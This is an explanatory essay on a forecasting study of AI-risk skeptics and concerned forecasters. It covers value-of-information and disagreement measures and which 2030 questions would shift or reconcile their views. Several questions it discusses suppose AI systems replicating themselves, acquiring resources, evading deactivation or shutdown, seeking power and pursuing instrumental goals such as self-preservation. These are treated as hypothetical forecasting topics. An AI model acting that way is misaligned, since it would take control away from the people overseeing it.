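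The ARC Evals result also shows how much the scores depend on the time people had. When FRI first asked nearly the same question as a ten-minute forecast, the skeptics' median POM was 0.05%. After an hour of thought it was 0.90%, while the concerned group's score barely changed. Forecasters never spent an hour on most of the other questions, so some of them may be better cruxes than they look. The rankings are also uncertain because there were only 11 people on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a small number of questions, including the concerned group's top five, kept roughly the same rank after allowing for chance.

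Participants could usually find a question more informative to them than their group's favorite. If each participant learned only the answer to the question they found most valuable, the median POM would be 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. For a skeptic whose forecast is 1%, a POM of 9.53% is roughly equivalent to a crux with a 20% chance of happening that would move the forecast to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. These medians are probably somewhat too high, because picking each person's highest result out of 37 also picks out their most careless answers. But they suggest that a group's median hides a lot of disagreement within the group about which questions matter.

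### Questions that were worth nothing

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median member of both groups, which means that at least half of the people in each camp would not have changed their forecast at all. They were whether, by 2030:

- the US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023
- the US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment
- AI alone writes five review articles in reputable journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten
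- at least four peer-reviewed papers show AI models in different domains developing convergent instrumental subgoals
- at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals without limit
- Democrats and Republicans differ at least twofold in how many of them call AI a top priority

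Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents tend to develop convergent instrumental subgoals, which would help with almost any goal. Examples include acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. The hypothesis is central to many arguments for AI risk.

Economic growth is a surprising entry on this list, because people who expect AI to transform the world often talk about growth. Several participants pointed out that the US had grown at about 4% in the 1980s or late 1990s, so another such period wouldn't be much evidence about AI. But one of the hour-long questions asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, and its median POM for the concerned group was 8.93%, the highest of any question in the study.

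The median concerned participant gave mandatory testing an 80% chance and the median skeptic 10%, one of the largest differences on any question. One side will turn out to have been badly wrong, yet neither expected the answer to affect their forecast for 2100. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that three concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the study because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. Perhaps mandatory testing was too narrow a measure of that response, or perhaps people are bad at predicting what will change their minds.

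Both camps thought instrumental convergence mattered, but the two questions about it seem to have failed because of their wording. One concerned participant said such behavior would be easy to demonstrate, and another said the forecast depended entirely on who was judging.

### Red flags

Some events would greatly change people's forecasts but score low on VOI because people think they are very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call the alarming ones red flags. One is a pair of incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The median skeptic would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened, but gave it only a 0.2% chance. For someone with exactly those numbers, the scenario accounts for less than 3% of the total probability of catastrophe (0.2% × 1.3% is 0.0026%, out of 0.1%), so their forecast would barely fall if the incidents didn't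 happen.

Some developments would lower the forecasts of AI risk. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2%. Both camps gave such a solution a 5% chance, but it would not change the median skeptic's forecast. The developments that would lower the skeptics' forecasts were mostly signs of delay, since many skeptics expected AI to become powerful eventually but thought it would take longer than this century. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic would halve their forecast to 0.05%.

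Someone deciding what to research should prefer questions with a high VOI, but a list of red flags is more useful for deciding when to sound an alarm, even if each flag is improbable.

The list isn't very stable, though. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about escalating deaths, their median probability of catastrophe if such deaths occurred was 37%, which made the event a red flag. After an hour it was 17%, below their initial estimate, which made the same kind of event mildly good news, perhaps because people had thought about how the world would respond.

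### Why near-term answers explained so little

None of the 2030 questions captured more than a small share of what the median member of either group could learn. Rosenberg and colleagues offer several explanations, some of which apply more to one side than the other.

The simplest explanation is that 2030 is too early, since it was less than seven years away and the forecasts were about 2100. This fits the concerned group well but the skeptics less well. The concerned group's most informative question by far was the one about growth by 2070, and the experts in FRI's interview project also expected to learn much more from later events. For the skeptics, the growth question had a median POM of only 0.02%, and the superforecasters in the interview project had expected to learn about as much from 2030 questions as from later ones.

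A second explanation, the averaging rule, is only partial. Under this rule, a skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, which limits how much skeptics can expect to learn in absolute terms. The maximum VOI is about 70 times as high for someone at 25% as for someone at 0.1%. The rule therefore explains why the skeptics could not be expected to close much of the gap by raising their forecasts. It does not explain why their best question captured only about 1% of what they could have learned, because POM already corrects for their lower maximum. It also places no such limit on the concerned group, who had plenty of room to lower theirs.

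The study may have missed the best cruxes. FRI's staff chose the 33 questions from about 250 ideas and wrote them quickly. The questions on instrumental convergence failed, which shows that this process could lose a good topic. Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to find better questions.

People may also have read the same question differently. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may imagine a laboratory incident that only technically meets the criteria. Each then reports how they would react to a different event. One skeptic objected to the ARC Evals question on similar grounds, saying that the models might only barely have the three abilities and that the question didn't require anyone to be harmed.

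A related ambiguity is what a conditional forecast should include. If the US passes strict AI laws, the laws might reduce the risk, but they might also have passed because AI did something frightening. FRI's wording allowed participants to consider only the first possibility or both. Judging by their rationales, most considered both, so their answers don't show whether they thought a policy was a good idea.

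Finally, FRI asked about each event separately, but two answers can be much more informative together than on their own. For instance, learning that AI has become extremely capable might leave someone's forecast unchanged if it makes both a wonderful and a terrible future more likely. Learning whether developers can control such a system would then change the forecast. The question about 15% growth seems to have had a similar problem. Ten participants thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought less, and four saw no difference, with both camps divided. Some argued that very useful AI must be fairly controllable, and others that it must be fairly powerful. In the interview project, superforecasters said that four bad events together would raise their forecasts more than tenfold. Nobody collected forecasts for combinations of events here, so adding up the scores for individual questions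 wouldn't show how much the camps would learn in total by 2030.

### The case that the camps disagree about the long run

If the camps don't differ much over what they would learn by 2030, they might differ over what happens later. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed everyone about the longer term. Both camps expected "powerful AI," meaning AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, to exist by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed sharply about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never."

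The skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Even if AI could do more than 95% of mental tasks, many important ones might still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind, because physical skills that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Useful training data might run short, or people might choose not to deploy AI. The median skeptic put a 20.4% chance on powerful AI being developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

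FRI then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making people so miserable that average life satisfaction falls below 4 out of 10. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of them would happen within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the camps disagree less when forecasts cover a longer period and a broader range of harms.

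These are two separate changes, and they have different effects:

| Outcome and period | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the bad outcomes in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

Counting milder disasters accounts for most of the convergence when the gap is measured as a ratio, and the extra nine centuries add relatively little. In percentage points, counting milder disasters widens the gap, and only the longer period narrows it. The camps therefore disagree about how bad things would get as well as when. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.02%.

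The difficulty of killing every last person explains only part of the gap between the skeptics' forecasts and the concerned group's. FRI tested this by asking about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about what AI systems would want. The concerned participants argued that a very capable system pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to take resources from humans or remove them as a threat. The skeptics replied that few of the many possible goals require exterminating anybody, and that violence and deception have drawbacks. Some also expected AI trained on human material to pick up human values. The skeptics accepted that instrumental convergence was possible but wanted to see it happen before treating it as likely.

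### The case that they disagree about more than AI

Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that the camps reason differently in general. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and theories about it usually turn out wrong. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, and thought base rates were of little use for something as new as AI.

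The two camps made the same argument in opposite directions. Skeptics said human extinction was improbable because many things would have to go wrong, while concerned participants said many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If avoiding catastrophe requires five such things to go right, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. The arithmetic doesn't show which outcome requires many conditions and which is the default.

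The evidence for this explanation is thinner than for the others. It comes mostly from the researchers' impressions of participants' comments, and they admit that they don't know why people prefer one style of reasoning. The clearest numerical evidence concerns peers. Neither side would learn much if the other's authorities changed their minds, but someone could distrust alignment researchers because of their views on AI in particular. The tournament provides better evidence of a difference that extends beyond AI, because people who were worried about AI were also more worried about nuclear weapons and disease.

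### What later studies add

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied the disagreement using what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, rather than forecasts. The researchers used several language models to break down the guests' arguments into individual premises, then to compare optimists with pessimists and identify the claims on which they contradicted each other. On existential risk, this produced 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. The table compares the disagreements at the root of these conflicts, meaning those that did not follow from another disagreement, with how common each kind of premise was.

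| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

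This supports FRI's view that the camps disagree mainly about how the future will unfold. It may also help explain the weakness of near-term questions. A causal claim, like a conditional forecast, is roughly a claim about what would follow from an event, and finding out whether the event happened won't settle a disagreement about that. But the analysis can't show whether the disputed forecasts concern the years before or after 2030, and it has no category for disagreements about which kinds of evidence to trust. It also covers only what guests on one podcast chose to say, mostly without replying to each other.

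The survey of 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is closer to a test of worldviews. Respondents tended to fall into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people could switch off if it misbehaved. The other saw it as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. FRI's explanation would predict that beliefs cluster this way, but the survey asked only about AI.

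The survey also makes it plausible again that skeptics haven't encountered the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), explaining about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Reading a short passage about AI risk hardly changed respondents' views. The skeptics in FRI's study had far more exposure than that and still didn't change their minds, so unfamiliarity probably explains the average machine-learning researcher's views better than it explains theirs.

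FRI's results also fit the objection in *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* fairly well, since the two camps often seemed to picture the future in terms of different events. Of the 37 sets of forecasts, 17 had no value for the median skeptic, compared with seven for the median concerned participant. Progress in lethal technology was among the skeptics' best questions but had no value for the median concerned participant. A solution to alignment was among the concerned participants' best questions but had no value for the median skeptic. A forecaster whose answers gave a question zero value may have considered the event and concluded that it wouldn't affect the risk, or the event may not have been part of how they pictured the future. The brief notes that people wrote in ten minutes are rarely enough to tell which.

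## Which answers would bring the two sides closer, and why few do

Rosenberg and colleagues used the value of discrimination (VOD) to find questions that would bring two people closer together, since a question with a high VOI won't necessarily do so. VOD is how much less two people are expected to disagree about the ultimate question, U, once they learn the answer to a crux, C. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if it is negative.

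The researchers calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. For the median pair, 15 of the study's 37 sets of forecasts were convergent, 15 were divergent, and seven made no difference. The strongest convergent crux would remove only about 5% of the pair's disagreement.

### How the measure works

FRI measures disagreement with log scores rather than by simply subtracting one forecast from the other, because subtraction would make a skeptic's move from 0.1% to 1% look trivial. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree. If Bob is right, Alice would improve her expected log score by switching to his forecast, and if Alice is right, Bob would improve his by switching to hers. Their disagreement is the sum of these two improvements.

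Each improvement is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula FRI also uses for VOI. The sum of the two is known as Kullback's symmetric distance, as *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) explains. For two forecasts p and q, it simplifies to

D(p, q) = (p − q) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

D is the gap between two people's probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. If one person stays at 22.9% while the other rises from 0.2% to 2%, the gap between their probabilities shrinks by only 8%, but D falls by half.

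VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement afterward:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if yes + P(not C) × D if no]

The two people usually give C different probabilities, so FRI combines them into the single probability the formula needs. It converts both probabilities to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root, and converts the result back to a probability. If Alice says 99% and Bob says 1%, the pooled probability is 50%. Dividing VOD by D gives the percent of maximum (POM), because an answer can remove at most the whole disagreement.

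Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put the risk at 90% if AI causes "transformative" economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

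### Blake and Yael

None of the study's real questions came close to that. The strongest was the ARC Evals question, about whether evaluators will find by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. In the median pair on this question, the study called the skeptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | D (base-10 logs) |
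|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake's odds of a yes are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466. This is 0.026 below the current level, a reduction of roughly 5.3%, which matches the published figure of 5.35% apart from rounding.

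Rosenberg and colleagues also describe this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but the second figure appears to be wrong. Weighting the gaps in the table by the same 22.17% gives about 21.66 points, a reduction of 4.6%. Taking 5.35% off the original gap gives the published figure, so they seem to have applied a percentage from the log-score measure to the plain difference. The error is small and doesn't affect the ranking of questions.

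More importantly, a yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, widening the gap between them to about 30 points. Blake's view would barely change either way. The question still counts as convergent because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

The same is broadly true of the two groups. If no evaluator has found these abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 22.78%, because AI would have improved for years without showing a danger that many of them expected. Rosenberg and colleagues stress that the two sides would not both be moving toward a middle position. The median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator did find the abilities, but the median skeptic gives that only a 1% chance.

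The result depends heavily on Blake, who is not a typical skeptic. Suppose Yael were instead paired with someone whose answers matched the skeptics' medians: a forecast of 0.1%, a 1% chance of a yes, and a forecast of 1% after a yes. The same question would then remove about 17% of the disagreement, mostly because the pooled chance of a yes would drop to 6%, putting more weight on a no, which would lower Yael's forecast.

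### The most convergent and most divergent questions

The table shows some of the strongest questions in each direction. POM is for the median pair, and the other columns are group medians.

| Event by 2030 | POM of VOD | Chance of a yes, concerned | Chance of a yes, skeptics | Concerned forecast after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | +5.35% | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% |
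| A robot run by AI assembles a complicated model car from instructions | +2.81% | 20% | 5% | 25% / 20% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | +2.11% | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | +2.01% | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% |
| International agreements enforce a six-month pause in AI research | −1.48% | 5% | 3% | 9% / 22% |
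| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | −1.61% | 12% | 5% | 10% / 26% |
| Experts judge that alignment has a theoretical solution | −1.95% | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | −7.10% | 65% | 15% | 20% / 23% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | −10.33% | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% |

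The ten-minute version of the evaluation question scored 5.69%, slightly higher than the hour-long version in the table. One of the two versions was the most convergent 2030 question for 49 of the 121 pairs, or about 40%. The second-place question, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without being asked, was the most convergent for only seven pairs. Counting both versions gives the evaluation question an advantage, but the question about escalating disasters caused by AI reaches only 11 pairs when both of its versions are counted.

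The best convergent crux varied widely among the remaining pairs. Altogether, 23 of the questions were the best for at least one pair, including some that would increase the median pair's disagreement. As with VOI, the median doesn't show how much pairs varied. On the evaluation question itself, many pairs would disagree just as much after learning the answer, and a few would disagree more.

The most divergent question was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Its median pair was Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's would stay the same either way. Riley gives the researchers a 20% chance of becoming less worried and Claire gives them 1%, for a pooled probability of 4.8%. The researchers therefore probably won't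 become less worried, in which case Riley's forecast would rise and the two would end up further apart.

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would ignore the researchers' change of mind. One explained that if these people couldn't persuade him now, he wasn't sure why he should follow them later. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a question is less likely to be a useful crux if its answer depends on people who clearly belong to one side. This seems right, but the skeptics' distrust only partly explains the score. If Claire had agreed with Riley that the chance was 20%, the question would have scored −0.3%, which is almost neutral, even if she still ignored the answer.

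The order of these questions is quite uncertain. The 121 pairs come from only 22 people, so one person's odd answer affects 11 pairs. FRI's published resampling analysis tested the rankings by VOI rather than VOD. The order also depends on whether the questions are ranked by VOD or POM. The question about a 100-fold drop within a single month in the computing needed to match the best AI systems ranks second by VOD, but its POM is only 1.43%.

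### Why people must disagree about the crux

The averaging rule implies that two people who give C the same probability can't expect the plain gap between them to shrink. No question can have a positive VOD for them under FRI's log-score measure either.

To see why, suppose that both give C the probability c. Alice would forecast p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, and Bob would forecast q₁ and q₀. By the averaging rule,

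p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

q = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₀

The distance D is jointly convex. This means that if two pairs of forecasts are blended in the same proportions, the distance between the blended forecasts is at most the blend of the two distances:

D(p, q) ≤ c × D(p₁, q₁) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, q₀)

The left side is the current disagreement, and the right side is the expected disagreement after the answer. VOD is the left side minus the right, so it can't be positive.

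D is jointly convex in p and q. It can be written as q × g(p/q) + (1 − q) × g((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where g(t) = (t − 1) log t. Because g curves upward for every positive t, q × g(p/q) is jointly convex in p and q by a standard theorem. The other term is jointly convex for the same reason, and a sum of jointly convex functions is jointly convex.

Two people can disagree about the chance of catastrophe because they disagree about whether C will happen, or because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is given C's outcome. Learning the answer settles only the first disagreement. If they already agreed on the chance of C, there is nothing to settle, and the answer may expose a disagreement of the second kind that had cancelled out. For example, Alice and Bob might both put catastrophe at 10% and give a new law a 50% chance of passing. Alice would go to 5% if it passes and 15% if it fails, while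 Bob would do the opposite. Their estimates match today, but after the vote one will be at 5% and the other at 15%, whatever the result.

FRI's results fit this, although group medians are only a rough check. The two groups had the same median probability on three questions: whether alignment would have a theoretical solution, whether 15% of Americans would call AI the country's most important problem, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. None of the three had a positive VOD for the median pair.

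A good convergent crux needs people to disagree about C but agree, at least roughly, about what each outcome would mean. The groups were far apart on whether the US would require testing of AI systems, but that question's VOD was almost exactly zero because the answer would not change either group's median forecast. Both conditions are hard to meet together when people see AI as differently as these two groups did.

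### Why bad news that doesn't arrive narrows the gap

The concerned group gave the event a higher median probability than the skeptics did in 30 of the 37 sets of forecasts. They expected more AI disasters and dangerous abilities than the skeptics did, but also more regulation and more progress on alignment.

This explains most of the ranking. Under the pooled probability, the change that one can expect in a person's forecast is

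(pooled P(C) − own P(C)) × (forecast after a yes − forecast after a no)

For Yael, this is (22.17% − 31.5%) × 11.1 points, a fall of about 1.04 points. For Blake, it is a rise of less than 0.002 points, so almost all of the convergence comes from Yael's fall.

As long as skeptics hardly move in percentage points, whether the gap is expected to narrow or widen depends on the concerned participant. It should narrow if they think a piece of bad news is more likely than the skeptic does, because the pooled expectation is that they will be pleasantly surprised. It should widen if they think a piece of good news is more likely than the skeptic does, because the pooled expectation is that they will be disappointed. Applied to the group medians, this rule gives a prediction for 26 questions and gets the direction right for 22.

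Two nearly identical questions show how easily a question can switch from divergent to convergent. In the ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that the US would adopt at least four of Muehlhauser's 12 policies, and the median skeptic gave 15%. The question was one of the most divergent in the study. FRI later gave people an hour to consider whether the US would adopt at least five. This time the concerned group's median was 36% and the skeptics' was 50%, and the question was very slightly convergent, with a POM of 0.05%. The concerned group still regarded the policies as good news, but the skeptics now thought them more likely than the concerned group did.

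The question about escalating disasters went from slightly convergent after ten minutes to slightly divergent after an hour, because the concerned group no longer thought such disasters would be bad news. Whether some questions counted as convergent or divergent therefore depended on how long people had to think, although the evaluation question ranked near the top both times.

The concerned group expected to learn the most from the question about alignment researchers and the one about 15% economic growth by 2070. Both were also among the most divergent questions, and the growth question had a VOD of −5.34% of the maximum. Someone who picked questions only for how much the concerned group would learn could easily get answers that widened the disagreement.

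### Who expects the gap to close?

Blake and Yael would not both agree that the evaluation question is convergent. Blake gives a yes a 15% chance, so he expects Yael's forecast to average 0.15 × 30.5% + 0.85 × 19.4%, or about 21.1%. Yael gives a yes a 31.5% chance, so by the averaging rule she expects her own forecast to stay at 22.9% on average, and she expects Blake's to stay at about 0.2%.

| Probability of a yes used for VOD | Change in disagreement |
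|---|---|
| Blake's, 15% | −9.6% |
| FRI's pooled probability, 22.17% | −5.3% |
| Simple average, 23.25% | −4.7% |
| Yael's, 31.5% | +0.2% |

The published figure is therefore a compromise between someone who expects a fair amount of convergence and someone who expects none. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer FRI's pooling rule because they think of probabilities as more multiplicative than additive, and because the pooled chances of a yes and a no add up to 100%, which is also true of a simple average. Using a simple average would make little difference for Blake and Yael, but it would reduce the expected increase in disagreement for Riley and Claire from 10.3% to 6.6%, because FRI's rule gives more weight to the forecaster who is closer to certainty, and Claire's 1% is fairly extreme.

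How the gap will change depends on the true chance of a yes, which no pooling rule can determine. If Yael is right about that chance, we should not expect watching for these abilities to bring the two closer. If Blake is right, it probably will, because Yael will learn that she expected the abilities too soon.

In a related calculation, FRI weighted the changes that skeptics said they would make by the concerned group's probabilities. On the evaluation question, this made the skeptics' median VOI about 120 times the value calculated from their own probabilities, and the question rose from eighth to second in their ranking. The concerned group thus expected the answer to surprise the skeptics much more than the skeptics themselves expected. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that gaps like this give the two camps an opportunity to bet against each other.

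### What theory predicts about people who disagree

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning can lead each side to expect the other to come around, so that expectation is not necessarily a sign of arrogance. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove this result in *Information Validates the Prior*. In their model, two people, Anne and Bob, start with different beliefs and know each other's. Under fairly mild conditions, Anne expects new information to bring Bob's average belief closer to her own starting point, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still. Bob likewise expects Anne's average belief to move toward his starting point.

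Blake's and Yael's starting forecasts can illustrate this. Suppose, unlike in FRI's study, that they agree about how often each kind of evidence would appear if a catastrophe were coming and how often if it weren't:

| Chance of a yes if catastrophe is coming / if it isn't | Blake expects Yael to end at | Yael expects Blake to end at |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (no information) | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| 60% / 20% | 19.8% | 0.25% |
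| 90% / 1% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 100% / 0% (the answer to U itself) | 0.2% | 22.9% |

Blake thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, so he expects the evidence to be reassuring and Yael to accept it. Yael expects more frightening evidence, but she doesn't expect it to raise a 0.2% estimate by much unless it is very strong. Even for a question where a yes is three times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise, she expects Blake to move by only 0.05 percentage points. This is another reason why skeptics expect more convergence from weak near-term evidence than the concerned do.

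Kartik and colleagues also show that, under the same conditions, both people expect their disagreement to shrink, or at least not grow, as evidence becomes more informative. They measure disagreement by the difference in average beliefs, but note that Zanardo (2017) proved a similar result for a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

This is consistent with the result that agreeing on P(C) rules out expected convergence, because of the assumption about evidence. If Blake and Yael agree that a yes is more likely when a catastrophe is coming, but disagree about whether one is coming, they must also disagree about how likely a yes is. In the table's second row, Yael would give a yes a 29% chance and Blake 20%. If two people disagree about U but agree about C, either they both think C is irrelevant or they disagree about what it is evidence for.

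The assumption doesn't hold for the real Blake and Yael. Yael's answers imply that evaluators are about 1.5 times as likely to find the abilities if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, while Blake's imply a ratio of 1.1. They also disagree about how likely the finding is if no catastrophe is coming, with Yael at 28% and Blake at 15%. If Blake shared Yael's view of the evidence but kept his own forecast of catastrophe, he would put the chance of a yes at 28% and expect her forecast to fall only to about 22.6%, rather than the 21.1% he actually expects. By this reckoning, about four-fifths of the fall he expects comes from their disagreement about what AI will be able to do and what evaluators will find, and only a fifth from their disagreement about catastrophe itself.

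Agreeing on how to interpret evidence would not bring two people together quickly either. Yael's odds of catastrophe are about 148 times Blake's. Evidence they interpret the same way multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so the ratio would not change. Their probabilities get close only when enough evidence pushes both toward 0% or both toward 100%.

Kartik and colleagues summarize a line of research, begun by Blackwell and Dubins in 1962, as showing that under general conditions the opinions of Bayesians merge in the long run as observations accumulate. The main condition is that the people agree about which events are possible. This is reassuring about disagreements where evidence keeps arriving, such as whether a coin is biased, but the result puts no limit on how long merging takes. A few answers by 2030 may be far too little evidence to bring together people whose odds differ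 by a factor of 148.

People can also move in opposite directions after learning the same thing if they have different background beliefs. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people who disagree about some further fact can each respond reasonably to the same evidence and end up further apart. Two Bayesians can't move in opposite directions if they agree about how likely the evidence would be if U were true and if it were false.

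The question about 15% economic growth seems to be an example of this. Even the concerned group split six to five over whether such growth would be good or bad news, which depends roughly on whether AI that useful would have to be under human control.

The evaluation question has a milder version of the same problem. Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly all participants would become more worried after a yes, but the concerned group's comments were more mixed. One person would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would be somewhat reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it by 2030, and a third couldn't tell which effect was larger. The concerned group's median forecast after a yes was 25%, the same as its initial median. It might help to ask separately whether AI has the dangerous abilities and whether anyone would detect them in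 time, so that an answer about one isn't mistaken for evidence about the other.

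## Whether narrowing disagreement helps anyone decide

Value of information (VOI) and value of discrimination (VOD) both describe how the answer to a forecasting question would change people's forecasts. But someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution against an AI catastrophe needs to know whether the answer would lead to a better choice. An answer can bring two forecasters closer together without changing what either would do, and it can settle the choice even if it moves them further apart.

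### What an answer is worth to someone who has to choose

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the standard way to value information in their 1961 textbook, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. An answer's decision value is how much better you expect to do if you learn the answer before choosing than if you choose now. It is zero if no answer would change your choice. For one person choosing alone, it is never negative, because that person can always ignore the answer.

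Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that probabilities alone can't determine the value of information, because it also depends on what is at stake. In his example, a firm is bidding for a contract. The work will cost the firm between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid will be between 0 and 2, with every value in each range equally likely. If the firm makes its best bid without knowing either number, its expected profit is about 0.28. Learning its own cost would add only about 0.01 to that, while learning the rival's bid would double it.

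The same reasoning applies to a precaution against AI catastrophe. Suppose that the precaution costs 1 and, if a catastrophe is coming, averts a loss of 100. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects to lose 100 × p without the precaution and 1 with it, so it pays for itself above a threshold of 1%. If she chooses sensibly, her expected loss is the smaller of the two:

L(p) = min(1, 100 × p)

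Decision value = L(P(U)) − [P(C) × L(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × L(P(U|not C))]

This is the VOI formula with expected loss in place of entropy. It is a simplification because P(U) has to mean the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, whereas FRI's participants were forecasting a future that includes whatever precautions people take.

### Whose decisions entropy describes

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, worked out when a measure of information corresponds to decision value. They call a measure valid if it gives the value of news in at least one decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

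- news never contains a negative amount of information
- news that leaves beliefs unchanged contains none
- the order in which someone receives two pieces of news doesn't affect the total she expects to get from them

The plain distance between a forecast before and after the news fails the last condition, but the squared distance passes.

Entropy-based VOI, FRI's measure, also passes because it corresponds to at least one decision problem, that of choosing which probability to report when you are paid according to a log score. It therefore gives the value of information to a forecaster paid this way, but not necessarily to a policymaker. The log score's penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, and Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty.

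Someone considering a single precaution cares only about whether her forecast is above or below the threshold, and by how much. If the threshold is 50%, news that moves her from 49% to 90% is very valuable, but news that moves her from 51% to 90% has no value, because she would have acted anyway. Her uncertainty does the most harm when her forecast is right at the threshold, whereas entropy is highest at 50%, whatever the threshold is. The table shows the difference for the precaution with a 1% threshold.

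| Forecast | Entropy (base-10 logs) | Most that any answer could save |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.99 |
| 22.9% | 0.234 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.301 | 0.50 |

The person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% has a forecast with about 12 times the entropy of the 1% forecast, but would gain only half as much as the person at 1% from learning whether the catastrophe is coming.

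VOI does have a broader interpretation. For a yes-or-no outcome, Frankel and Kamenica show that every valid measure is a weighted total of the decision values at all possible thresholds. Entropy gives a threshold r the weight 1/(r(1 − r)), which spreads the weight evenly over the log odds, so thresholds from 0.1% to 1% together count about as much as those from 1% to 9%. VOI is therefore a sensible general-purpose measure for, say, a foundation that doesn't yet know which precautions it will consider or what they will cost. But once the foundation knows the cost, VOI can rank questions in the wrong order. Dai and colleagues also caution that different measures of usefulness can rank the same questions differently.

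VOD can't be the decision value for any one person, since it is often negative.

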